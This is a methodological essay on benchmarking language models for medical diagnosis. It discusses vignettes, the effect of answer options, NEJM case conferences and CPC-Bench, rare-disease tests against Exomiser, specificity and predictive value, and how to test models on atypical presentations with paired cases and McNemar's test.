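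The patient blames his orthopnea (breathlessness when lying flat) on a bad back. His infection and smoking suggest a lung problem, and his knee limits his activity, which hides how easily he gets out of breath. He doesn't mention his wrists because he sees no connection, and nobody has ordered an ultrasound. The examiner's version already supplies the relevant findings, so some researchers turn vignettes into conversations to test whether a model can uncover them.

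Kopka and Feufel make the same criticism of the symptom-checker vignettes. Clinicians mostly write them afterwards, using diagnoses, laboratory results and examinations that a person at home does not have. This matters less if the intended user is a doctor who has already examined the patient and will type in a summary much like the vignette. It weakens the assumption that the cases resemble the intended patients when the public will use the chatbot.

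### Typical pictures, intended answers and tidy data

Vignette patients tend to resemble textbook cases. Kopka and Feufel describe the usual cases as idealized and unambiguous, and some are cases for which few people would consult a program, such as recurring mouth ulcers that the sufferer already recognizes. Their proposal could make this worse, because they advise evaluators to drop any vignette on which success does not correlate with success on the rest of the set. This is normal practice in test design and catches badly written cases, but it would also remove unusual cases that mislead otherwise good systems. They acknowledge that their framework leaves the problem of atypical cases unresolved.

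The reference diagnosis of an invented case is whatever its author had in mind. If a reader argues well for a different diagnosis, there is no patient whose biopsy could settle the matter. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, all five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, so did the one or two physicians who saw the case. These cases may have been hard, or the text may have fitted another disease better, but we can't tell which from the results alone.

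Exam questions have the same weakness, despite years of use. Twelve models all missed 107 of the 3,076 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the official answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. Models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake, so these results are a reason for clinicians to review the questions but don't prove that the answer key is at fault. Removing the doubtful questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models, so faulty keys are a bigger problem for claims about absolute accuracy than for comparisons between models.

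Exam vignettes rarely include irrelevant details, for a good educational reason. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "extraneous or misleading information" among the flaws that examiners should avoid, because it distracts prepared students from the point of the question. But a doctor spends much of a consultation deciding what to ignore, and a vignette doesn't test this skill if the test-taker can assume that every detail is relevant.

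Information missing from a vignette can be hard to notice. Of the 45 vignettes from 2015, twelve had no examination or laboratory findings and three had no distinct diagnosis. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* excluded all fifteen when it reused the set. Symptom checkers expose such gaps by asking questions the vignette doesn't answer. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a five-year follow-up of the 2015 audit, two physicians had to add details such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was. Without such additions, the person entering the vignette has to guess. Because of this problem, *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking* had two lay people and four experts enter the same 139 vignettes.

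Giving a language model the whole vignette at once makes the comparison cleaner because the model does not depend on anyone's guesses. But the model can also assume that anything the text leaves out is normal, which is usually correct in a vignette. If a real record does not mention the patient's legs, that may only mean nobody examined them.

### What answer options add

A list of answer options lets the test-taker guess correctly by luck, recognize an answer that would not have come to mind, or eliminate the others without being sure of the right one. It also shows what kind of answer the examiner wants, such as a disease rather than its cause.

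Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the combined effect by asking the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost about 24 to 40 points, and the two that Google had specialized for medicine lost the most. A judge model marked the free-text answers, and an outside expert (a veterinarian) agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts.

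Guessing explains only a small part of the 31-point fall. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then implies k ≈ 76%, so guessing accounts for about six points.

Another part of the 31 points comes from questions that have more than one right answer without their options. One item asks for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, and a model that gives one the examiner did not think of will be marked wrong. The same can happen when a question asks for the best next step and several steps are reasonable. The paper is accurate in saying that the medical content did not change, but some of the questions became impossible to mark fairly. The 31 points are therefore an upper estimate of how much the options helped the models.

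Questions that ask only for a diagnosis are less open to this objection. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on five datasets with and without answer options, and every model scored lower without them on every dataset. On a set of skin cases, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. The size of the drop depends heavily on the questions. One small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 79% to 25% on the skin cases but by only 16.6 points on MedQA. The drop also depends on the model. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, larger models outscored smaller ones from the same family by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without, so multiple choice makes small models look closer to larger ones than they are.

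Wrong options can also help a test-taker guess the answer. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* found that implausible wrong options raise students' scores, presumably because students can discard them without knowing the subject. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions that come with a medical image, and replaced the four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. This made the questions easier when the model had the image, but harder when it didn't. Without the image, the model chose correctly 37.7% of the time with the original options and 20% with the unrelated ones, which is the rate expected from blind guessing among five options. The original options must have helped the model guess without the image.

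### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through exam questions or match them to familiar patterns. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

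| Model | Original questions | Modified questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least. Their losses were still statistically significant, though DeepSeek-R1's drop amounted to six questions.

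Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. That premise is doubtful, because the original question requires choosing the option that fits best, while the modified one requires deciding whether any option fits well enough. Suppose an examiner removes amyloidosis from the breathless man's options and leaves an inherited disease of the heart muscle. That disease also thickens the walls, and nothing in the vignette strictly excludes it, so a careful reader could defend choosing it. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns examiners against "none of the above" because, where judgment is involved, the candidate has to weigh each option against everything the list leaves out. The 32 questions that failed the clinician's check suggest that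 the substitution often fails to produce a sound question.

People also do worse on questions when the correct answer is "none of the above". Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?*, describes an earlier experiment in which participants answered more trivia questions correctly from memory than when "none of the above" was the right option. They avoided that option even when they could have produced the answer unaided. In Little's own four experiments, including "none of the above" as a wrong option did no measurable harm, so the difficulty seems to come from having to choose it. The participants' lower scores don't show that they had no knowledge of the subject, and Bedi and colleagues had no human group to show how large a drop is normal.

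Newer models still show the effect. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, made the same kind of substitution in 2,382 questions from four datasets, and 21 of 23 model configurations lost accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 78.6% to 68.4% and Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 65.9%. Among questions they had originally answered correctly, both models failed more than a quarter of the modified versions. But the researchers made every model answer immediately, without written reasoning, so the results don't show how much of the lost accuracy longer reasoning would recover.

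*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed right answers, but in a format where several questions share one pool of possible answers. The best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an answer to 54% of the medical questions whose right answer had been removed. It did the same on 17% of such questions in QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, so the tendency to pick something from the list is not limited to medicine.

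The drop that Bedi and colleagues found is good evidence that a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model performs when it isn't shown the right answer. But it only weakly supports pattern-matching as the explanation, because a tendency to avoid "none" would produce the same result. Researchers could separate these explanations by first giving each model the 68 questions without options. If a model gives the right answer unaided but then picks a wrong one from the modified list, the error comes from the list rather than a lack of knowledge. That failure would also matter in practice, e.g., when a referral letter suggests three diagnoses and all three are wrong.

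## Published case reports as test cases

A case report describes a real patient, unlike an invented vignette, and doctors have usually confirmed the disease before anyone writes the report. Researchers have turned thousands of case reports into test items, including many of the NEJM's clinicopathological conferences (CPCs).

### From conference to test item

At a conference, doctors from Massachusetts General Hospital present a patient. An expert who typically had no part in the patient's care reasons through the differential, and then the hospital's doctors reveal the results of further tests and the final diagnosis. The published version keeps this order under standard headings. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) used these headings to divide each case. They gave models the "Presentation of Case" and nothing from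 the "Differential Diagnosis" section onward, and they took the reference diagnosis from the last section containing the term "diagnosis".

If the breathless man's case were presented at a conference, the presentation would include his need for extra pillows at night, the crackles in his lungs, his wrist operations and a written description of his ultrasound. It would stop before the scans and laboratory tests that confirmed amyloidosis. Including those results would reduce the item to a test of reading comprehension, while omitting the ultrasound might leave too little information for anyone to make the diagnosis.

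Ordinary case reports have less regular headings, so a person usually decides where to cut the text. For *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026), Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues used 392 reports from the *American Journal of Case Reports*. One investigator removed the assessment and the differential from each report but kept the history, examination and test results, and a second checked the work.

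Judging whether a model's answer is correct can also be difficult. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, discuss a case from a 2021 conference in which the final diagnosis was an infected vascular graft with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. GPT-4's fourth suggestion was an infection of the aortic valve, which is similar but omits both the graft and the bacterium. In an earlier study of 80 NEJM cases, two scorers gave the same mark only 66% of the time.

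### A standard since the 1950s

Richard Cabot, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, made case conferences part of the Harvard curriculum in 1900, according to Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*. The NEJM, at first under an earlier name, has published them since 1923. When Ledley and Lusted proposed complex cases as a standard for medical computing in 1959, the series already offered hard, detailed cases with known answers, each with an expert's attempted diagnosis that could be compared with a computer's.

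The best-known early test appears in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982). INTERNIST-1 stored profiles of more than 500 diseases. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it explained, and lost points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings the patient did not have. The program settled on the leading disease if it was at least 90 points ahead of the next one.

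Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 conferences from 1969, a year whose cases they had not used during development. The program missed 18 of the patients' 43 major diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians missed 15 and the expert discussants missed eight. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the clinicians and discussants named 13 each. Most later studies left out the count of wrong diagnoses, although it is useful for judging how often a system misleads.

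The selection of cases favored the program. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 conferences and rejected the 23 that involved a major diagnosis missing from its database. This was a fair way to test the program's reasoning, but it made the program look more useful than it would have been, because they estimated that the database lacked 25 to 30% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They warned against using conferences to validate a program for clinical use.

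INTERNIST-1's users had to translate each case into a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings and could not record the order in which the findings appeared. GPT-4 could read the published text, and in 2023 Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman gave it 70 conferences from 2021 and 2022. Its first diagnosis was right in 27 of them (39%), and its list included the right one in 64%, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The lists averaged nine diagnoses, and the prompt set no limit, according to JournalFeed's *Can ChatGPT Solve the Tough Cases?* *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases* reports that the human discussants in 75 of the hospital's cases mentioned more, about 17 diagnoses each on average.

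### Ten tasks from one series

A discussant does more than name a disease, so Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench, which has ten tasks. They collected all 7,102 conferences published from October 1923 to February 2025 and 1,021 of the NEJM's Image Challenges, which are multiple-choice quizzes about a clinical image. The main diagnostic tasks use 377 conferences from 2015 onward. Ten physicians annotated a sample of cases by hand, and the researchers used these annotations to develop and check an automatic method for annotating the rest.

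The table gives results for OpenAI's o3 on nine of the ten tasks. In the tenth, the model must give the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which is then compared with the evidence the expert gave.

| Task | What the model does | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Ranks ten diagnoses from the text of the presentation | 60% first, 84% in the top ten |
| Testing plan | Proposes the next test or step in management | 98% appropriate |
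| Diagnostic touchpoints | Ranks diagnoses after each event in the patient's course | 27% listed after the first event, 29 points more by the fifth |
| Information omission | Ranks diagnoses with the normal findings removed | Top-1 accuracy about 4 to 5 points lower (average across models) |
| Question answering | Answers multiple-choice questions about the presentation | 88% |
| Literature search | Gives ten guesses at the paper behind a clinical claim | 32% |
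| Visual question answering | Answers multiple-choice questions about a figure | 72% |
| Visual differential | Ranks ten diagnoses from images and tables alone | 19% first, 40% in the top ten |
| Image Challenge | Answers the journal's picture quizzes | 82% |

o3 did better on the differential than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (78% in the top ten) and Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet (69%). Buckley and colleagues also compare o3 with physicians who scored 24% and 45%, but those figures come from an earlier study of 302 conferences, so the cases and the marking differed.

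The judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians on 86% of 1,467 differentials that they had marked in earlier studies. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% result runs from 55 to 65%, but it covers only chance variation among cases. If most of the judge's errors ran in one direction, they could move the score by more than the interval allows for. The 98% score for testing plans also needs careful interpretation, because a plan earned full marks if it included the tests the doctors had ordered, however many others it added.

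The literature task was mostly a test of memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the right paper for 49% of the claims. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, went from 25% to 47% once it could search a database of abstracts, even though more than half of the papers in it had no abstract. A low score on this task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do when it can look things up.

The image results affect how every text-only test should be interpreted. On the 230 Image Challenge questions that had a picture but no patient description, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 67%. o3 scored 55% on the radiology pictures among them. Given only the images and tables of a conference, o3 ranked the right disease first in 19% of cases, compared with 60% from the text. Much of the text consists of findings that a specialist has already put into words, such as the breathless man's "thick, stiff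 heart walls", which someone had to identify on an ultrasound.

Newer models have not clearly improved on o3's scores for conferences. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 61 selected NEJM cases. At the minimum reasoning setting, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.9% of cases and listed it in 75.5%. With more reasoning, these figures rose to about 58% and 82.5%. These scores are close to o3's, but the cases and marking were different, and with only 61 cases a score of 58% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The study was designed to measure how doctors' suggestions change a model's answers, not to rank models, but it shows that the reasoning setting alone can change a score by 14 points. A study that names a model without giving this setting therefore omits important information.

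### Dr. CaBot and the blinded comparison

Buckley and colleagues also built Dr. CaBot, a program that writes and presents a differential in the style of a conference expert. It runs on o3, can search the medical literature up to 25 times per case, and receives two published discussions of similar cases as examples to imitate. The researchers told it to avoid bullet points and concluding sections, which the published discussions lack.

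Five internal medicine physicians then read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the NEJM's expert, and tried to identify the source of each. They were right in 16 of 62 trials (26%), whereas readers who could see no difference would have been right about half the time. The physicians evidently noticed differences but tended to take them as signs of the wrong author. There were also fewer than 62 independent judgments, since one reader with a mistaken idea of how AI writes could get a dozen trials wrong for the same reason.

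The physicians also gave CaBot higher ratings for overall quality, justification, citations and how well it engaged the reader. These ratings are good evidence that a program can write a persuasive discussion, but weaker evidence that it can diagnose correctly, because a persuasive discussion can lead to the wrong disease. The NEJM published its first AI-generated diagnosis in October 2025, when it printed a CaBot discussion beside an expert's, with an editor's note that the text had "not been analyzed for correctness". Caruso reports that CaBot and the expert reached comparable diagnoses in that case.

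### Rare diseases and an older program

Language models did much worse on the largest collection of rare-disease reports. Reese and colleagues used 5,213 patients with 378 genetic diseases, drawn from 726 publications. Curators had already recorded each patient's case as a phenopacket, a standard file that lists findings as coded terms and marks each as present or absent. Software turned each file into a prompt that gave the patient's sex, ages and lists of findings. The researchers also ran Exomiser, an established program that matches coded findings to genetic diseases, on the same files.

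| | Right disease first | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

The six other language models did worse than o1-preview. One of them, a medical model called Medfound-176B, almost never found the disease.

The structured input probably favored Exomiser, which is designed to take coded terms, while a language model learns mainly from prose. A list of 16 findings omits the order of events and which finding troubled the patient most, much as INTERNIST-1's vocabulary did. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data came from tables in the publications, so often there was no narrative to give the models. They tried alternative prompts for four of the models, but not for the three from OpenAI, which included o1-preview. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview's list included the right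 disease for 78.3% of the 143 NEJM conferences. The diseases and the marking also differed between the two studies, so the input format can explain at most part of the difference in results.

Exomiser's disease profiles may also draw on some of the same publications as the test cases, which would have given it an advantage similar to that of a language model that has seen the answers. The Monarch Initiative, a research consortium, developed Exomiser and maintains the disease classification that the researchers used for scoring. This is a good reason for another group to repeat the test, though it is not evidence of bias.

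Other features of the study helped the language models. An answer counted as correct if it named the general disease without the genetic subtype. Exomiser ran without genetic data, although it is built to combine findings with a patient's genome. On 4,877 patients with both kinds of data, it ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time. Even without genetic data, Exomiser beat every language model whether a patient had few findings or many, so a shortage of detail does not explain the language models' lower performance.

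This study can't show whether current models would beat Exomiser, because its best language model dates from September 2024. Exomiser led by 12 points for the first diagnosis and by 22 points in the top ten. A newer model could plausibly close the first gap, since the top-1 score on NEJM conferences rose by 21 points between GPT-4 and o3, but the second would be harder to close. A fair rerun would give a recent model both the coded list and the original narrative, using reports published after its training cutoff. Until then, the result is useful mainly to geneticists who already code patients' findings and have to choose a program to analyze them.

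### Cases chosen for teaching

Journals favor rare and instructive cases. Arjun Manrai, who created CaBot with Buckley, told Caruso that the conferences are "filled with distractions and red herrings". Published cases are therefore harder than most cases a doctor sees, and a model that fails on 40% of them may do far better with ordinary patients.

But the selection also gives the test-taker a clue. Suppose the breathless man's findings are ten times as likely with amyloidosis as with the other causes of thick heart walls. If 5% of such patients in a clinic have amyloidosis, the findings raise the odds from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of 34%. If half of such patients in a teaching series have it, the findings raise the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91%. These numbers are invented, but the same findings do justify different answers in a clinic and in a teaching series.

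A model that recognizes a conference case can therefore be right to favor unusual diseases. Researchers sometimes even tell the model what it is reading, as Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman did when their GPT-4 prompt explained the general structure of the conferences. Favoring unusual diseases in a village practice would lead to needless biopsies. Because selection makes the cases harder in one way and easier in another, a model's accuracy with ordinary patients could be higher or lower than its conference score.

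### Writing with the answer in mind

Whoever writes a case report knows the diagnosis and has limited space, so they usually leave out unrelated details like the breathless man's bad knee. Buckley and colleagues describe the conferences as highly curated and dense with information, and warn that using them carelessly can overstate what AI can do in real diagnosis.

Two of the CPC-Bench tasks suggest how much models rely on this preparation. After the first event in a patient's course, o3 listed the right disease in only 27% of cases. Its success in the rest depended on later findings, most of which existed because doctors had examined the patient and ordered the right tests. Normal findings, such as "there was no lymphadenopathy" (no swollen lymph nodes), appear in a report only if someone thought to check and the author chose to include them. Removing them lowered top-1 accuracy by 4 to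 5 points.

Letters that doctors wrote before they knew the diagnosis avoid the problem of hindsight. Buckley and colleagues later tested CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, on letters about patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for people whose illnesses remained unexplained after earlier investigation. The network's specialists had found a diagnosis for 26 of these patients, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 (50%), which is impressive for such patients. This rate is much lower than o3's 84% on conferences, but the patients were also harder to diagnose, so the difference does not measure the effect of hindsight. For another 46 patients, CaBot matched the network's suggested diagnosis 33 times, but nobody had confirmed those suggestions.

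Wording may give the answer away more directly. Hirosawa and colleagues measured how predictable a diagnosis is from the text before it. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the case up to the words "The final diagnosis is" and calculated its perplexity for each candidate:

PPL(d | c) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where c is the case, d the diagnosis and x₁ to x_N the pieces of text that spell it. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was about as uncertain at each piece as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options. The median was 39.9 for the true diagnoses and 133.3 for wrong ones that larger models had suggested. In about nine lists out of ten that contained a correct diagnosis, it was more predictable than the average wrong one. It did not reliably beat the most predictable wrong one.

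This finding is consistent with foreshadowing but does not establish it, because the findings in a fair description of a disease are evidence for it and should also make its name more predictable. Hirosawa and colleagues add that the score depends on how common the words are, how long the name is and whether parts of it already appear in the case. The scoring model's training data may also have included these reports, which date from 2022. Researchers could separate evidence from hints by repeating the calculation on notes written before the diagnosis. If the gap in scores between true and wrong diagnoses shrank for patients with similar findings, the wording of the case reports would be a likely reason.

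In a small study of hospital records, *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations*, GPT-4 gave the right main diagnosis for four of six older patients whose diagnoses had taken a long time. For five of the six, an appropriate response depended on certain key words, such as "acid-fast bacilli in urine", a sign of tuberculosis. A doctor would rely on such findings too, but a published case report already includes them, while in a clinic someone first has to order the tests that produce them.

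### No healthy patients

A typical case-report test includes only patients with a disease worth publishing, so it cannot measure how often a model raises a false alarm. The consequences depend on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the disease:

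PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a serious disease, a model with 90% sensitivity flags nine of them. The number of false alarms among the other 990 depends on the model's specificity.

| Specificity | Sick patients flagged | Others flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
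| 80% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

At 95% specificity, doctors would investigate six or seven patients for each one who has the disease, which may be acceptable if the disease is deadly and the next test is cheap. At 80% specificity, they would investigate 23. Yet both versions of the model would score 90% on a collection of case reports about this disease, so a hospital couldn't use the score to tell which version it was buying.

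Models differ in how often they miss disease and how often they raise false alarms. *DALPHIN* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with pathologists, includes a task of deciding whether a tissue sample contains a neoplasm (an abnormal growth such as a tumor). Gemini found as many of the neoplasms as expert pathologists did, but its specificity was 35.7% below that of non-experts. GPT's specificity was close to the experts', but it missed more neoplasms than the non-experts did. On a test made up entirely of neoplasms, Gemini would have matched the experts and GPT would have scored below the non-experts. These results concern images, so they don't show which model raises more false alarms when it reads text.

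Adding patients without serious disease makes it possible to estimate a model's specificity. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests whether models recognize which patients need prompt attention, using 900 synthetic patients, of whom 260 have benign conditions. That is enough to estimate specificity for synthetic patients, but serious cases are still far more common than in a clinic. A model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 576 of the 640 serious cases and 52 of the benign ones, for a PPV of 92%. In the clinic above, the same model would have a PPV of 4%. A hospital should therefore check that the test's sensitivity and specificity hold for real patients, then use them to recalculate the PPV for its own patients.

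## Atypical presentations as test cases

A 78-year-old woman comes to an emergency department tired, nauseated and short of breath. She is having a heart attack, but she has no chest pain, the symptom that textbooks list first. Because heart attacks are common, a collection of rare diseases contains no cases like hers, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to whether the model would include a heart attack in her differential diagnosis.

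Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers on atypical presentations. They suggest basing a standard definition on one from 2008, which defines an atypical presentation as having "a shortage of prototypical features". These are features that most patients with the disease have, that appear in its advanced stages, or that textbooks list.

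### Rare diseases and atypical findings

Bayes' rule separates the two ideas. For a disease D and a set of findings F,

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F).

Both rare and common diseases can present typically or atypically. A rare disease has a low P(D), because few patients have it. An atypical presentation has a low P(F | D), because few people with the disease have those findings.

The table uses invented numbers. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are with the disease than with the other possible causes. The odds of the disease after considering the findings are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

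| Patient | Odds before the findings | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with crushing chest pain | 1:4 | 35 | 35:4 | 90% |
| Heart attack with fatigue and nausea only | 1:4 | 0.25 | 1:16 | 6% |
| Rare disease with textbook findings | 1:1,000 | 9,000 | 9:1 | 90% |

Diagnosing the rare disease requires knowledge of its usual findings. Every model has information about heart attacks, but the woman's findings point away from one. Success with rare diseases is therefore weak evidence of success with atypical presentations of common ones. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a July 2026 comparison, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of 40 rare diseases correctly, so rarity alone doesn't necessarily make a case hard. Some collections mix the two kinds of difficulty.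 *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) used 3,562 reports of uncommon cases, which include rare diseases, unusual presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis from a list of options in 87.9% of them, but this average doesn't give its accuracy on the unusual presentations alone.

The 6% in the table also affects the choice of scoring rule. A good doctor would not rank a heart attack first for this woman but would keep it on the list as a cannot-miss diagnosis. Top-1 accuracy penalizes that reasoning, so a test of atypical cases should give credit for a cannot-miss diagnosis anywhere on the list, or check whether the model orders an electrocardiogram.

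### Published cases and misdiagnosed patients

Published case reports are the easiest source of atypical presentations. *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction* (Khan, Karim and colleagues, 2023) collects reports of heart attacks that did not look like heart attacks, which researchers could turn into test items. These reports have the same problems of selection and hindsight as other case reports.

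Atypical cases can also come from hospital records of patients whom doctors first misdiagnosed. In one Japanese study that Harada and colleagues cite, 64.1% of misdiagnosed patients had an atypical presentation, compared with 29.4% of the others. Sampling misdiagnosed patients thus roughly doubles the share of atypical cases, but about a third of the sample would still be patients with typical presentations who were misdiagnosed for some other reason. Comparing a model with the original doctors would also be unfair, because the sample includes only cases they got wrong, and a model that solved even one would beat them. A fair comparison needs other doctors who work through the same records without knowing how they were chosen.

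### GPT-4 on 25 atypical cases

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 25 vignettes from a special issue of a Japanese journal. The vignettes came from real patients and recorded an initial misdiagnosis and the final diagnosis. Two physicians graded each case from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical) and consulted a third when they disagreed. A week after the issue appeared, the researchers pasted the Japanese text into ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses.

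| Grade | Cases | Right disease first | Right disease in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 25 | 3 (12%) | 11 (44%) |

In one grade 2 case, a heart attack in a 55-year-old woman, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis second. In the most atypical group, it missed appendicitis, rectal cancer and a tear in the wall of the aorta.

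Shikino and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as cases become more atypical. Their results fit that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. The correct diagnosis was among the top five in 9 of 15 cases in grades 1 and 2, and in 2 of 10 in the more atypical grades 3 and 4. Their chi-squared test gave P = 0.048 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.10. These counts come from their case-by-case list. Their summary table has four successes in grade 1 instead of five, and with that count the chi-squared test also gives about 0.10.

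The diseases also differed between grades. Grade 1 included asthma and caffeine intoxication, while grade 4 included acute leukemia, which is not a common disease. GPT-4 may have done worse in grade 4 because the diseases were harder to recognize in any form. The researchers also didn't report how often the two physicians agreed on a grade before discussing it. Their kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on whether an answer matched the diagnosis. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 struggled with these 25 patients, whose doctors were also wrong at first, but it can't isolate the effect of atypicality.

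Grading is hard to standardize even for a single disease. Only 34 of the 56 papers that Harada and colleagues reviewed described how they defined or measured an atypical presentation, and papers on heart attacks used different criteria. Some counted every patient without chest pain. An older one counted anyone without the classic pain behind the breastbone, so a man with a sharp pain in his side would be atypical there and might be typical elsewhere. Harada and colleagues propose recording four kinds of features instead:

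- primary features, such as chest pain in a heart attack
- suggestive features, such as sudden fluid in the lungs, which would make a doctor consider the heart
- uncommon features, such as discomfort in the throat
- chameleon features, which are typical of some other disease

Two raters can more easily agree on whether a vignette mentions chest pain than on whether to score it 2 or 3. But the scheme is new, and Harada and colleagues say it still needs validation.

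### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

Editing typical vignettes lets testers compare typical and atypical presentations of the same disease. An expert writes two versions of each case, one with the usual findings and one without them, keeping the patient's age and sex the same. The model then answers both, preferably in separate conversations.

Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs, with these invented results:

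| | Atypical version solved | Atypical version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical version solved | 50 | 20 |
| Typical version missed | 6 | 24 |

The model solves 70% of the typical versions and 56% of the atypical ones. The difference is (20 − 6)/100, or 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24. McNemar's test uses only the 26 pairs in which the two results differ. If atypicality made no difference, those pairs would split about evenly. With b = 20 and c = 6,

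χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 26 ≈ 7.5,

which gives P ≈ 0.006. An exact calculation, safer when the counts are small, gives 0.009. A researcher who treated the versions as two unrelated sets of 100 cases would get P ≈ 0.04, because that analysis throws away the matching.

McNemar's test also suits comparisons of two models on the same cases. In the orthopedic study, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 27 of the 40 cases, nine fewer than each of the other three models, and each comparison with DeepSeek had a P value of 0.004. With a difference of nine cases, the exact test gives this value only if the better model solved every case that DeepSeek solved.

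Editing a typical vignette to make it atypical is harder than the statistical analysis. Suppose an expert deletes the chest pain from a textbook heart attack. If the text still mentions that a drug relieved "the pain", the vignette contradicts itself. If the expert also deletes the abnormal electrocardiogram and the blood test for damaged heart muscle, nothing suggests a heart problem any more, and a model that answers "stomach infection" may be right. If both results stay in, they reveal the diagnosis and the missing pain hardly matters. A sensible compromise is to end the vignette before the test results and score whether the model's list of possible diagnoses includes a heart attack. Clinicians who have not seen the original should then check that such a patient could exist and that the reference diagnosis still belongs on the list.

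Deleting a symptom also leaves the model with less information, which could lower its score by itself. A third version of each case, which omits an equally informative detail but stays typical, would help separate this effect from the effect of atypicality. Doctors should take the test too, because they also do worse on atypical cases. In an experiment that Harada and colleagues cite, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a stroke with atypically mild symptoms, and none misdiagnosed a typical one. A model's 14-point drop might be smaller than the drop for doctors taking the same test.

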